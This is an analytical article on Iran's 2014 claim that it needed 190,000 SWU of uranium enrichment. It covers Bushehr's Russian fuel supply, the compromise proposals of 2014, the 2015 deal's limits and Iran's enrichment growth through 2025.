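According to The Iran Primer, NuclearEnergy.ir's report acknowledged that Iran was not producing fuel rods for power stations and said that Iran was negotiating with Russia about making Bushehr's fuel in Iran. But the report argued that Iran had relevant experience from making fuel for the Tehran and Arak reactors and could test Bushehr fuel in the Tehran reactor. It said that if Russia would not agree, Iran could lawfully make "minute alterations" to the existing design and produce the fuel itself.

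Iran's best evidence that it could make its own reactor fuel is the Tehran reactor. Its engineers had learned to make fuel for this US-supplied reactor, so they might eventually copy a Russian assembly too. But the Tehran reactor uses very little fuel. The World Nuclear Association counts 39 assemblies for it, containing 51.5 kg of uranium in total, about a tenth of the uranium in a single Bushehr assembly.

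The work for Arak was closer to what Bushehr required, since it involved making pellets and loading them into rods. By May 2015 Iran had made 36 prototype assemblies and 11 final ones for Arak, as well as two with uranium enriched to 3.4 percent. Arak had never started up, so none of this fuel had been used in the reactor it was meant for. Tests in the Tehran reactor would have helped only a little, because it is a 5-megawatt research reactor in a pool of water, while Bushehr produces 3,000 megawatts of heat in water under high pressure.

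Small changes to the Russian design would not have solved the engineering problem, even if NuclearEnergy.ir was right that they would get round Russia's rights to it. If Iran changed very little, it would still need the Russian specifications to make the rest of the fuel assembly correctly. If it changed more, it could no longer rely on the Russian fuel's operating record and would have to run its own tests to show that the new fuel was safe.

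Hibbs also thought that Rosatom, which was trying to sell reactors around the world, would never let Iran load its own fuel without safety assurances and cover for legal liability. Formally, Iran had a good deal of freedom to use its own fuel. In the 1992 agreement on building Bushehr, it took full responsibility for operating the plant safely. Its regulator has rules for approving the design and manufacture of fuel, although the World Nuclear Association describes the regulator as part of the AEOI, which would also make the fuel.

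In practice, Iran could hardly run the reactor against Russia's wishes. In May 2012 a Russian nuclear official said there was "not a single Iranian operator at Bushehr". Iran took over the plant in September 2013, but in January 2014 a Russian company still had 270 employees insured to work in the country. Russia could also hold back spare parts. Iran seems to have accepted that it needed Russian agreement, since it raised the use of domestic fuel with Moscow in December 2021 (Sinaiee, 2021, *Iran Tells Russia It Wants To Use Domestic Nuclear Fuel*).

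Iran might have been able to get a licence. A factory at Yibin in China had been making assemblies for Russian-designed reactors under licence since 2010, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia to build eight more reactors in Iran* (2014). In November 2014 Russia and Iran agreed to study whether Iran could make fuel components too. Rosatom said that assembling fuel in Iran would be economic once all eight planned new reactors were connected to the grid. Iran had one reactor at the time, so by Rosatom's standard a fuel factory would not be economic for many years.

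Russia also had money at stake. Hibbs wrote that Russia had lost hundreds of millions of dollars building Bushehr and hoped to recover some of that by selling fuel. In an article carried by Common Dreams (2014), Anton Khlopkov, director of the Center for Energy and Security Studies in Moscow, described fabrication as a "big business, which nobody wants to lose". He did not rule out a partnership if Iran compensated Russia.

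### What Russia had promised

Iranian officials cited a 2021 expiry date, and their critics cited a lifetime promise. Both are genuine, and they come from different documents.

The lifetime promise is in Article 5 of the Russian-Iranian agreement of 25 August 1992. The Russian text, *Соглашение между Правительством Российской Федерации и Правительством Исламской Республики Иран о сотрудничестве*, is in FAOLEX, a legal database run by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The two governments set no price for the fuel. Under Article 6 they left the terms to later contracts, and in 1995 they again left the price and conditions of later deliveries to a separate agreement.

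The ten-year limit comes from one of those contracts. The IAEA profile records that Iran signed it with the Russian company TENEX, and that TVEL, Rosatom's fuel subsidiary, later replaced TENEX. Accounts differ on when the contract ended, probably because they start the ten years at different points. Yurman (2010), writing in *Iran's commercial reactor is not the problem* as technicians were loading the first fuel, said Russia would supply fuel for the next ten years, which gives 2020. Hibbs counted from the start of operation in 2011, which gives 2021. Salehi's "eight years", from a July 2014 interview summarised by Iran Watch, gives 2022. If the ten years ran from the start of commercial operation in September 2013, the contract would have lasted until 2023.

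The Arms Control Association is therefore mostly right that Russian supply would end only if Iran chose not to renew. Russia could not stop supplying fuel in 2021 without breaking the 1992 agreement, but it could ask for a higher price. The governments had agreed only to hold consultations in a dispute, with no arbitration or penalty. Iran was protected mainly by Russia's wish to keep selling fuel, and Iranians who distrusted Moscow had some reason to consider the written promise weak.

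In the 1992 agreement, Iran also promised not to further enrich nuclear material supplied under it unless Russia agreed. Both sides promised not to pass technical documents to companies outside the project, which would have made it harder to give Bushehr's plans to a separate fuel maker.

In November 2014, four months after Khamenei's speech, Russia and Iran added a protocol to their 1992 agreement under which Russia would supply complete fuel assemblies for eight new reactors for as long as they ran. Iran's agreement to buy this fuel weakened any argument that it needed a large enrichment plant for those reactors. The main possible use left for 190,000 SWU was to fuel Bushehr's first reactor, which Russia had already promised to do.

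### Whether partial capacity was worth having

Iran could answer that lacking one part of the fuel supply is a poor reason not to build another. This is a fair reply to Hibbs and Heinonen, but a limited one. Iran needed Russia's help to make Bushehr's fuel but could build centrifuges without anyone's permission, so it made sense to start with the centrifuges.

The reply is less convincing as an argument for 190,000 SWU. Most of the output of a plant that size would have had no civilian use until Iran had a licensed fuel factory, unless Russia agreed to turn the enriched uranium into assemblies. Fabrication also takes years to develop and does not give a country the means to enrich uranium for a bomb. If the aim was fuel for Bushehr, Iran could have developed fabrication first and added centrifuges as the factory neared completion. Hibbs's own proposal tied a gradual increase in enrichment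 to fuel that Russia would fabricate.

A reactor of Iran's own design would have avoided the problem of Russian rights. The AEOI had been planning a 360-megawatt one at Darkhovin since 2007. Its enrichment needs, scaled down from Bushehr's, would be roughly 40,000 SWU a year, about a fifth of Khamenei's figure. Hibbs thought most of his doubts about fuel for Bushehr also applied to Darkhovin, and he doubted that Iran could make the reactor's pressure-bearing parts.

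Salehi defended Iran's enrichment capacity as insurance. He said in July 2014 that Iran did not want to do all its enrichment at home, but that suppliers should know it "has the ability to produce" the fuel if they ever refused to supply it. This argument was reasonable for the Tehran reactor, whose fuel Iran could fabricate.

Enriching its own uranium would probably not have protected Iran against a Russian refusal to supply fuel for Bushehr. If Russia refused to sell fuel, it would hardly keep providing the specifications and staff that Iran needed to load its own. Iran's case would be stronger if Russia had already licensed an Iranian fuel factory and handed over the know-how, as it had in China. Without that, the centrifuges could at most have given Iran some leverage, and little if the supplier knew that Iran could not fabricate the fuel.

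Iran could also have used a small plant to build up a reserve slowly. Its stock of enriched gas in May 2014 contained nearly 6 tonnes of uranium, about a fifth of one reload. With the centrifuges it was running, it would have needed ten years or more to enrich enough for a full reload. On the Princeton assumptions, that reload in gas form would have been enough feed for more than 25 weapons. Iran would still have had to turn it into fuel assemblies. Einhorn suggested storing a reload of finished Russian fuel at Bushehr, which would have kept the reactor running for just as long.

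## Compromises on timing and the 2015 settlement

In 2014 Iran was operating up to 10,000 SWU a year of enrichment capacity and said it would need 190,000. Five days after Khamenei's speech, Hibbs wrote that the parties could not compromise by letting Iran have about 100,000 centrifuges. A plant half the size Khamenei described could still have enriched uranium for a bomb within days, and it would have had little civilian use while Iran was unable to make fuel for Bushehr.

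Iran and the six powers were estimating need for different years. Iranian officials expected the need to begin when the Russian contract ran out in about 2021, while the six powers counted only what Iran would use before then. They could therefore agree on a small plant for now without agreeing on its eventual size. They still had to settle when Iran could start expanding it and whether Iran would have to prove anything first.

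### Proposals for delayed growth

Glaser and colleagues proposed that Iran hold its operating capacity at about the current level for five years while it retired its IR-1 centrifuges and started up the IR-2ms already installed at Natanz. About 1,000 IR-2ms would more than meet the needs of a converted Arak reactor, and at most another 1,000 would meet those of the four research reactors Iran planned, if it built them by 2019. Meanwhile, Iranian engineers would develop a centrifuge fit for an industrial plant. About 10,000 centrifuges with a capacity of 10 SWU a year each could fuel Bushehr. The halls at Natanz could hold at most half the IR-1s needed to do this.

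Iran could also make the parts for those 10,000 machines in advance and store them under IAEA supervision, but it would not assemble them or install the connecting pipes. Inspectors would soon notice if parts left the store. Glaser and colleagues estimated that Iran would then need at least six months to get the first thousand machines running. Since it could already enrich enough uranium for a bomb in less time with the centrifuges at Natanz, the stored parts would hardly shorten its breakout time. This was a good answer to Iran's argument about lead time, because Iran could do much of the slow work without enlarging its plant.

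Because Iran would be free to build a plant large enough for Bushehr after the five years ended, Glaser and colleagues wanted the parties to use that time to negotiate a multinational plant for the Middle East. Germany and the Netherlands had taken a similar approach when they merged their national plants into Urenco. Glaser and colleagues suggested that no country be allowed to both make the centrifuges and host the plant, so a plant using Iranian machines would have to be outside Iran. If the talks failed, Iran would have the parts for an industrial plant and no agreed alternative to assembling them. Al-Monitor, which saw a draft of the proposal, noted that it still raised concerns about breakout.

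Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, proposed holding Iran at or below its existing enrichment capacity for six to ten years in *A Solution for the Iranian Uranium-Enrichment Puzzle* (The National Interest, 2014). Iran could expand towards the end of that period if it satisfied the IAEA that any weapons experiments had stopped and showed that it could not obtain fuel abroad. It would also leave its better centrifuges unassembled until there was "a demonstrable need for commercial-scale enrichment".

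Of all the proposals, Kimball's took the phrase "practical needs" most literally, because Iran would have had to face a fuel shortage before it could expand enrichment. It also gave Russia an effective veto, since Russia could prevent a shortage by continuing to sell fuel, which it was willing to do. Kimball may have seen the problem. Ten days later, in the Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Talks Alert, July 21*, he kept the condition about past weapons work but dropped the one about foreign fuel. He also suggested helping Iran learn to make fuel for Bushehr.

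By the autumn the Arms Control Association was working with Crisis Group, which described the dispute over practical needs as "essentially political" (Crisis Group). They proposed that Iran halve its capacity for three to five years and return to its 2014 level by 2021, if it could show that any weapons experiments had ended. The agreement would last 11 to 16 years, during which capacity would rise no further (Arms Control Association). Iran would receive fuel for Bushehr in advance. The proposal would have postponed the industrial plant until after the agreement ended, possibly as late as 2030.

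Hibbs proposed that Iran start using its centrifuges for civilian fuel at once. It would begin with about 10,000 SWU a year, enough to enrich about a tenth of the Bushehr reactor's yearly fuel. Iran would send the enriched uranium to TVEL in Russia, which would make it into fuel for Bushehr, so Iran would not have to fabricate the fuel itself or accumulate enriched uranium. Iran could add centrifuges, up to the capacity Bushehr needed, as it answered questions about past weapons work, dealt with concerns about Arak and accepted stronger inspections.

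Zarif had already described something similar. Global Issues' *Zarif Reveals Iran’s Proposal for Ensuring Against “Breakout”* (2014) reported in June that Iran would immediately convert each batch of LEU into oxide powder for Bushehr's fuel. Since Iran could not make the fuel assemblies, it would presumably have had to send the powder to Russia for at least several years. But Iran was still asking for many more centrifuges, while Hibbs would have started with those it was already running.

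### Zarif's offer to hold current levels

Zarif dropped the demand for immediate growth on 14 July, a week after Khamenei's speech. Sanger's *Iran Outlines Nuclear Deal* (2014) reports that he told the New York Times Iran could accept a deal that essentially froze its capacity for several years. In return, the six powers would treat Iran like any other country with a peaceful nuclear programme once the freeze ended, according to the opening of the interview in Energy Bulletin. The Hindu's *Iran offers to halt nuclear expansion for deal with world powers* (2014) put the freeze at about seven years.

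Seven years from 2014 was 2021, when Iranian officials expected Bushehr's fuel contract to end. Zarif was therefore offering to wait until roughly when Iran said it would begin to need the larger plant.

Kerry dismissed keeping the current number of centrifuges, according to Reuters and DPA's *Iran could accept deal to halt nuclear program for seven years* (2014). The Arms Control Association also judged the offer insufficient, though it saw a clear break from Iran's earlier claims that its needs were growing. Even if Iran kept no LEU gas, its breakout time at that capacity would be about six months, half what Washington wanted.

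But that calculation also suggested a compromise. Global Issues' *Zarif and Kerry Signal Momentum on Nuclear Pact* (2014) pointed out that American officials knew they could lengthen Iran's breakout time by cutting its LEU stock as well as its number of centrifuges. If Iran kept very little LEU and halved its enrichment capacity, its breakout time would be about a year.

| Proposal in 2014 | Capacity at the start | What would allow growth |
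|---|---|---|
| Glaser and colleagues | about the 2014 level | five years passing; then, if possible, a multinational plant |
| The National Interest (Kimball) | the 2014 level or less, for 6 to 10 years | answers to the IAEA and proof that Iran could not obtain fuel abroad |
| Arms Control Association and Crisis Group | half the 2014 level, for 3 to 5 years | proof that weapons experiments had ended; then a return to the 2014 level |
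| Hibbs | about 10,000 SWU, for Bushehr's fuel | cooperation on past weapons work, Arak and inspections |
| Zarif | the 2014 level, for about 7 years | the freeze running out |

Iran did not publicly withdraw its 190,000 SWU figure, and the parties also missed their November 2014 deadline. In April 2015 they agreed on an outline that limited Iran to 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, and they kept that limit in the final text.

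### The limits of July 2015

The E3/EU+3 and Iran concluded the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* in Vienna on 14 July 2015. For ten years, Iran would enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, all at Natanz. It would store the other centrifuges there, including the IR-2ms, under continuous IAEA monitoring, and take IR-1s out of storage only to replace broken ones. Fordow would keep 1,044 IR-1s but have no uranium for 15 years. At about 0.9 SWU a year each, the centrifuges still enriching at Natanz would supply about 4,500 SWU a year, around half of Iran's previous operating capacity and a little over 2 percent of the 190,000 SWU it claimed to need.

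For 15 years, Iran could also hold no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium gas and enrich to no more than 3.67 percent. The stock limit explains how the six powers could accept 5,060 centrifuges after insisting on about 1,500. Under the Princeton assumptions, 300 kg is about a fifth of the LEU needed for one bomb, so Iran would have to start mostly from natural uranium. Enriching enough for a bomb would then take roughly 4,300 SWU, or 11 to 12 months at 4,500 SWU a year. Reconnecting the cascades would add two weeks, bringing the total to almost exactly a year.

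The same limits nearly ruled out making fuel for Bushehr. Three hundred kilograms of uranium hexafluoride gas contains about 200 kg of uranium, less than half the amount in a single Bushehr fuel assembly. If the reactor's fuel is about 4 percent enriched, as internal plant documents indicate, the limits also barred Iran from enriching uranium enough to make it.

The negotiators mentioned "practical needs" in the preface but did not tie the limit of 5,060 centrifuges to a list of reactors or fuel requirements. For heavy water, the liquid used in the Arak reactor, they estimated Iran's needs at 130 tonnes before the rebuilt reactor started up and 90 tonnes afterwards, and required Iran to offer any excess for export. They could therefore base a limit on need when they agreed on the uses.

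The limit of 5,060 centrifuges matched neither side's estimate of Iran's enrichment need. It exceeded what the six powers had counted as present need and was far too low for Bushehr. The two sides agreed that the rebuilt Arak reactor would hold about 350 kg of uranium dioxide. Enriching a full core to 3.67 percent, with 0.3 percent tails, takes about 1,400 SWU. The 5,060 centrifuges could do that three times a year, although the reactor would need only part of a core each year. Supplying the Tehran reactor's 830 SWU as well would still have left spare capacity. The limit makes sense only as the number of centrifuges that gave a one-year breakout time with a small stock of LEU.

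### Fuel supply and fabrication

In the provisions on fuel, the six powers responded more directly to Iran's complaint about 2009, which Khamenei had used to justify domestic enrichment. If no company would sign a contract to fuel the Tehran reactor, they would themselves supply uranium enriched to 19.75 percent for as long as the reactor ran. They would send it in lots of about 5 kg, each only after inspectors had confirmed that Iran had used the previous one for fuel or to make isotopes.

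Finished Russian fuel assemblies did not count against the stockpile limit, so Iran could store reloads for Bushehr, as Einhorn had suggested. Iran could also sell surplus LEU abroad in exchange for natural uranium, which it was short of. An international partnership would make Arak's first core abroad, then help Iran test and license its own fuel for later loads.

The commitments on power-reactor fuel were weaker. The parties promised to help Iran meet international standards, and a technical working group would decide which fuel made in Iran could be excluded from the stock limit because it would be hard to turn back into gas. Annex III, published by the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, commits the six powers only to "seek to cooperate" on joint design, licences and fabrication equipment. Russia did not have to hand over the rights to Bushehr's fuel. Still, these provisions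 addressed the part of the fuel supply that Iran most lacked, and a fuel factory would have made a later request for more enrichment easier to defend.

### The confidential plan for later years

Iran would move gradually from 5,060 IR-1s to an unlimited programme. It undertook to follow its own long-term enrichment plan, which it would submit to the IAEA, and the agency would check each year that Iran was keeping to it. The E3/EU+3 and Iran published the early steps. From the end of the eighth year, Iran could make up to 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year without rotors, the spinning parts that do the enriching. After the tenth year, it could make complete machines at the same rate. It would store these under monitoring until it needed them, much as Glaser and colleagues had proposed for parts.

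The parties kept the rest of the plan confidential, but the Associated Press (AP) obtained it in July 2016. According to the AP report in The Christian Science Monitor, *Iran deal add-on will relax nuclear restrictions after Year 10, report says*, Iran would begin replacing its IR-1s with 2,500 to 3,500 better centrifuges in year 11. The following month, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran’s Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) quoted the plan section by section.

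| Years after January 2016 | Iran's permitted centrifuges | Capacity (SWU a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 5,060 IR-1s | 4,500 to 5,060 |
| 11 to 13 | IR-2ms or IR-4s gradually replacing the IR-1s | rising to about 12,500 |
| End of 13 | as above, plus one full cascade each of IR-6s and IR-8s | about 14,600 |
| 14 and 15 | no stated limit on IR-2ms or IR-4s | no stated limit |

The number of machines Iran could install in years 11 to 13 depended on their output. If each IR-4 delivered 3.6 SWU a year, Iran could install 3,500, and if each delivered 5 SWU, it could install 2,500. Either way the total came to about 12,500 SWU. This avoided the confusion between machines and capacity that had followed Khamenei's speech. The rule had a small gap, because the limit stayed at 2,500 for machines that delivered more than 5 SWU, so machines delivering 6 SWU would have given Iran 15,000 SWU.

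It is unclear when year 11 starts. The AP and the Institute for Science and International Security both say 2027, but ten years from January 2016 is January 2026.

It is also unclear how far the plan was Iran's own. The Iran Times (2016) called it a unilateral Iranian document that was not part of the negotiated deal, while the AP's diplomatic source called it an integral part of the deal, approved by all six powers. Iran submitted the plan in its own name, but the two sides had negotiated its contents, and Iran had promised in the deal to abide by it. This arrangement suited a government that had refused to let foreigners decide what its people needed. *Iran Requests IAEA Review Security* (Davenport, 2016) reports that after the leak, Iran asked the IAEA to review how it protected sensitive information, and the agency denied being the source.

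Even at the end of year 13, Iran would have had less than a tenth of Khamenei's figure and about a seventh of the Princeton estimate of Bushehr's needs. But Araghchi told the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the supreme leader, that Iran could reach 190,000 SWU within 15 years using IR-6 and IR-8 centrifuges (Daoud, *Key Iranian Negotiator*). AzVision's *Iran to submit uranium enrichment plan to IAEA in 3 months* reports that he described a 15-year plan for one million SWU.

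Neither claim fits the production limits. If Iran had made 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s every year from the end of year 8 to the end of year 15, it would have had 1,400 of each. By the Institute's estimates of 6.5 SWU a year for an IR-6 and 13 for an IR-8, those machines could supply about 27,000 SWU a year. To reach 190,000, Iran would also have had to install about 43,000 IR-2ms or IR-4s, nearly all of them in the last two years. In practice, Iran would have had to wait until after 2031 for Khamenei's plant, about a decade later than Salehi had said it would need it.

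### The dispute over the expiry dates

The six powers had ruled out industrial-scale enrichment in July 2014. A year later, they agreed that Iran's programme would undergo a "gradual evolution, at a reasonable pace" into a commercial one. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal* described the arrangement as lifting restrictions over time until Iran had a large nuclear industry, in the hope that Iran would not misuse it.

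The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that under the plan breakout time would fall from a year to four months by the end of year 13, and expected Iran to build towards 100,000 SWU after that. It warned that this growth could raise the risk of war, possibly as early as year 9. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Iran’s Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks* claimed that the plan would shrink breakout time to "a few weeks or less".

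Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary, replied that the administration had promised a one-year breakout time for only ten years, and that the limits on stockpile and enrichment level would last for 15 years. Mark Toner, a State Department spokesman, said that breakout time would not "go off a cliff" and that the ban on an Iranian weapon would never expire (The Christian Science Monitor).

Moniz was right about the promise, but the stock limit did not rebut the Institute's analysis, which had already allowed for it. With 14,600 SWU a year and only 300 kg of LEU, Iran would still need about four months to break out. The limit was a better response to the Foundation's argument because, while it lasted, Iran would need about 55,000 SWU a year to break out in four weeks, nearly four times the capacity planned for year 13. A breakout in weeks was therefore mainly a danger after 2031, or at the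 end of the deal if Iran expanded very quickly from year 14.

Defenders could also point to inspections that outlasted the cap. The IAEA would monitor Iran's stocks of centrifuge rotors for 20 years and its uranium ore concentrate for 25. This monitoring would make a secret plant harder to build, but it would not give other governments more time to react if Iran used a large declared plant to enrich uranium for a weapon. The Institute also feared that a large programme could help Iran hide a small secret one.

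Critics also objected that the deal let Iran expand enrichment on set dates, whether or not it needed the uranium by then. Kimball had wanted expansion to depend on evidence of a fuel shortage, and Hibbs on continued cooperation, but under the deal Iran could expand once enough years had passed. If the IAEA concluded early that all Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use, the E3/EU+3 would lift some sanctions sooner, but Iran would not get more centrifuges sooner. Ministers were to review the deal every two years and could change it only by consensus, so the six powers could not postpone the expansion on the ground that Russia was still fuelling Bushehr.

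The argument for fixed dates is that Iran would probably not have accepted a test of need that its opponents could control. Under Kimball's original condition, any government willing to sell Iran fuel could have kept the limit in place indefinitely. Fixed dates were also consistent with the interim agreement's promise that the special limits would end, and they avoided another argument about Bushehr. The Institute itself accepted that Iran might never use all the capacity it was allowed, because its advanced centrifuges might work badly or it might decide that buying enriched uranium was cheaper.

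In April 2025, Iran International described the approaching expiry of key restrictions as one of the core criticisms of the deal. The United States had withdrawn from the deal in 2018, so the expiry dates were never tested as the negotiators had intended.

### What each side gained

The six powers got most of what they wanted on capacity. Zarif had offered to freeze Iran's programme until about 2021, but Iran had to halve it and wait until at least 2026 to expand. Iran would have little more than 2 percent of the 190,000 SWU for ten years, and Salehi's date for the full amount fell well within that period. Our World had predicted in 2014 that Washington would give up its demand for deep short-term cuts. Washington gave up only part of that demand, accepting more than three times as many centrifuges as it had proposed in July 2014.

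Iran's main gains would come later. It kept an enrichment plant larger than its research reactors required, obtained fuel guarantees, and won the six powers' agreement to an eventual commercial programme. Its forecast of future need gave both sides a reason to let the limits expire. Breakout time did not, because a large plant could produce enough material for a bomb as quickly in 2031 as in 2015. The forecast did not determine the size of the plant or the exact date of any increase, since neither 2026 nor 2031 matched the end of the Russian contract.

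Iranian negotiators were still bargaining over the size and timing of enrichment capacity in 2026. Early that year, they presented a written plan with roughly five times the capacity allowed in 2015, according to US officials quoted in New Kerala's *US claims Iran pushed five times nuclear enrichment*. That would have been about 23,000 to 25,000 SWU a year, roughly an eighth of Khamenei's 190,000. In May, during a ceasefire with the United States, Iran reportedly offered to freeze enrichment for up to 15 years and then resume it on a limited scale (i24NEWS's *Iran presents US 3-step plan*).

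## Whether the forecast need arrived

In July 2014 Salehi said that Iran would need 190,000 SWU a year in about eight years. Eight years later Iran still had one power reactor, apparently running on Russian fuel, and its working centrifuges supplied less than a tenth of that capacity. Iran had begun abandoning the 2015 deal's limits in 2019, so the deal does not explain the shortfall.

### Khamenei's order of June 2018

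President Donald Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States would leave the deal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program*. On 4 June, four years after he first gave the figure of 190,000 SWU, Khamenei told the AEOI to make arrangements to reach it within the framework of the deal. In the same speech, excerpted in Iran Watch's *Supreme Leader* (2018), he still described the need as a future one, complaining that European governments expected Iran to endure sanctions and also give up nuclear activities "which we will certainly need in the future".

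The AEOI's first steps were modest. The next day, Salehi and his spokesman, Behrouz Kamalvandi, said they planned to produce more uranium gas, build a factory for centrifuge rotors and open a centre at Natanz for making new centrifuges (Iran Primer, 2018). Salehi said opening the centre did not mean assembling centrifuges, which Iran would do only if the deal collapsed. The French foreign minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, disliked the announcement but agreed that Iran was still within the deal.

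Kamalvandi also said Iran had been due to reach at least 190,000 SWU by the end of a 15-year plan under the deal, and that the AEOI had expected to reach 250,000. Like Araghchi's claims in 2015, these figures far exceeded what the deal's limits on making centrifuges would have allowed.

Salehi went further that week and told state television that Iran could reach 190,000 SWU within 10 months (IRNA). That capacity would have required about 29,000 IR-6 centrifuges at 6.5 SWU each. Almost seven years later, Iran had about 13,400 advanced centrifuges of all types, according to *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2025).

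Salehi's figure of 300 tonnes of uranium a year for the plant also conflicts with an earlier AEOI statement. According to the World Nuclear Association, the AEOI said in April 2017 that four power reactors, including the first two at Bushehr, would need a total of 600 tonnes a year. That averages 150 tonnes per reactor, half of Salehi's figure.

In November 2019, seventeen months after the order, an AEOI official said Iran had 8,660 SWU of capacity and expected about 11,000 within days, according to Press TV's *Iran's enrichment capacity reaches 8,660 SWUs* (2019). Iran had been running about this much capacity in 2014.

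Iran's newer centrifuges were also breaking at a rate of 20 percent a year, compared with under 1 percent in Russia and Europe, according to a 2020 analysis of inspectors' reports cited by the World Nuclear Association. In July 2020 an explosion at Natanz damaged a building where Iran made centrifuges.

The following month, while the United States was trying to restore UN sanctions, the AEOI wrote on Twitter that it had taken "big steps" to supply 190,000 SWU (News Ghana's *Iran says takes "big steps" to boost uranium enrichment capacity*). This seems to be the last time the AEOI publicly repeated the figure. Iranian officials do not appear to have used it in the 2025 and 2026 talks.

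### Bushehr's fuel and the new reactors

Bushehr would need Iranian enrichment only if Russia stopped supplying its fuel or Iran replaced the Russian fuel with its own. Iran did try to replace it. In December 2021 Mohammad Eslami, by then head of the AEOI, said he hoped to start using Iranian fuel at Bushehr under contracts that Iran and Rosatom had yet to sign. Sinaiee, who reported his remarks, added that Russia had last delivered fuel in April 2020.

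No agreement seems to have followed. The World Nuclear Association's profile of Iran, which covers events into 2024, describes Bushehr's Russian fuel supply as secure for the foreseeable future. It mentions Iran's own fuel plant at Isfahan only as "potentially" serving the reactor.

Little public information is available about deliveries after April 2020, so it is partly an inference that Russia kept supplying fuel. The inference is fairly safe because Iran had no known factory for Bushehr's fuel assemblies and no known licence to make them. The reactor also needed less fuel than usual in at least one of those years. In 2021 Iran generated 3.1 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity, about 1 percent of the country's electricity, compared with Bushehr's usual 6 to 7.

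Building more reactors would also have increased Iran's need for enrichment. In 2014, Iran was aiming for 8,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2025, but by then it had only 915 megawatts, all from the first reactor at Bushehr. The World Nuclear Association describes the status of the other projects.

| Project | Planned output (megawatts) | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Bushehr 2 | 1,057 | under construction since November 2019; listed for 2028 |
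| Bushehr 3 | 1,057 | excavation under way in January 2021 |
| Darkhovin | 360 | launched in December 2022, with eight years' work expected; site works from October 2023 |
| Hormoz, four reactors | 5,000 | launched in February 2024, with no reactor type announced |
| Makran coast, two reactors | 200 | proposed |

Eslami said in 2021 that the second and third Bushehr reactors were about 23 months late, and he wanted Rosatom to speed up and pay compensation. Finishing them would not require Iranian enrichment, because Russia has agreed to fuel them for life. Darkhovin would be different, since Iran is designing that reactor itself, but even on the AEOI's schedule it would not be ready before about 2030.

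The research reactors were late too. Albright and colleagues report that in early 2025 Iran still had not begun commissioning the redesigned reactor at Arak and expected to operate it in 2026. The Tehran Research Reactor was therefore the only reactor in use that clearly needed Iranian enrichment.

The six powers' forecast was therefore much more accurate than Iran's. They had expected Russia to keep fuelling Bushehr and Iran to build new reactors slowly, if at all.

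Iran could still say it had wanted the capacity as insurance, but that argument would do little to defend a forecast that gave a date and an amount.

### Capacity and the 60 percent stock

Iran's enrichment capacity eventually grew quickly. In the next table, the 2019 figure is from the AEOI. The later figures are estimates from Institute for Science and International Security reports by Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2022) and Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2024), both titled *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, and by Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso.

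| Date | Operating capacity (SWU a year) | Share of 190,000 SWU | Stock of 60 percent uranium gas (kg of uranium) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2014 | 7,000 to 10,000 | 4 to 5 percent | none |
| November 2019 | 8,660 | 5 percent | none |
| September 2022 | 16,600 | 9 percent | 55.6 |
| May 2024 | 19,000 | 10 percent | 142.1 |
| February 2025 | 43,800 | 23 percent | 274.8 |

In February 2025, four months before Israel and the United States bombed its plants, Iran had 58,763 SWU of installed capacity, including idle machines. This was a little under a third of Khamenei's figure of 190,000 SWU and nearly 60 percent of the Princeton estimate for Bushehr. Advanced centrifuges accounted for almost nine-tenths of the installed capacity.

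Under the confidential plan that accompanied the 2015 deal, Iran would have reached only about 12,500 SWU between years 11 and 13. It passed that level in 2022. Between May 2024 and February 2025 it more than doubled its operating capacity, and if it had kept adding centrifuges at that pace, it would have reached 190,000 SWU around 2029. Iran correctly said in 2014 that a large plant would take many years to build, but it underestimated how many.

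If Iran had used all the capacity it was operating in February 2025 to enrich uranium to 3.5 percent, it could have made roughly 12 tonnes a year, a little under half of what the Bushehr reactor uses. Instead, it used much of that capacity to make uranium at 60 percent, with uranium at 2 to 5 percent as feed. Albright and colleagues observe that Iran had not made a priority of stockpiling the 2 to 5 percent material, which they call "at odds" with its claim to want reactor fuel.

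When the bombing began on 13 June 2025, Iran had about 6 tonnes of uranium in gas form enriched to 5 percent or less, about a fifth of a reload for Bushehr. Its enrichment capacity had grown fourfold since May 2014, but its stock of this uranium was almost the same.

Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which power reactors do not use. By an IAEA yardstick, that is enough for 10 nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further, according to *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, an October 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times.

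Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent in April 2021 and said the material was for targets, pieces of uranium that operators irradiate in the Tehran reactor. But by September 2022 it had turned only about 2.1 kg into targets, under 4 percent of its stock at the time, and it had made no more targets since March. In December 2024 it began feeding 20 percent uranium into the cascades at Fordow, which raised the plant's monthly output of 60 percent uranium almost sevenfold. *Iran Builds Up Near Weapons-Grade Uranium Stockpile Despite Nuclear Talks* (Norman, 2025) reports that the stock of 60 percent uranium reached 408.6 kg by May 2025.

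By the standard formula, making 440.9 kg of 60 percent enriched uranium from natural uranium, with 0.3 percent tails, takes about 55,000 SWU. Iran enriched in several stages, so the true figure will differ somewhat. The same amount of enrichment work, at the same tails, could have enriched the uranium for nearly half a year's fuel for Bushehr.

Iran's stock of enriched uranium also shortened breakout time more than the added centrifuges did. In February 2025 Albright and colleagues estimated that Iran could make its first 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium at Fordow in less than a week. This was close to the speed the six powers had feared from a plant of 190,000 SWU. Iran reached it with less than a quarter of that capacity because it had already done most of the enrichment. A limit on SWU alone would not have prevented this, which is a good argument for the 2015 deal's separate limits on enrichment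 level and stock.

### Whether the need was a pretext

The United States and its European allies say that enriching to 60 percent has no civilian justification. On that view, reactor fuel was a pretext, and Iran wanted a large plant so that it could make a bomb if it chose to. Iran's use of its centrifuges after 2021 fits this explanation well, as does its failure to build a factory for Bushehr's fuel.

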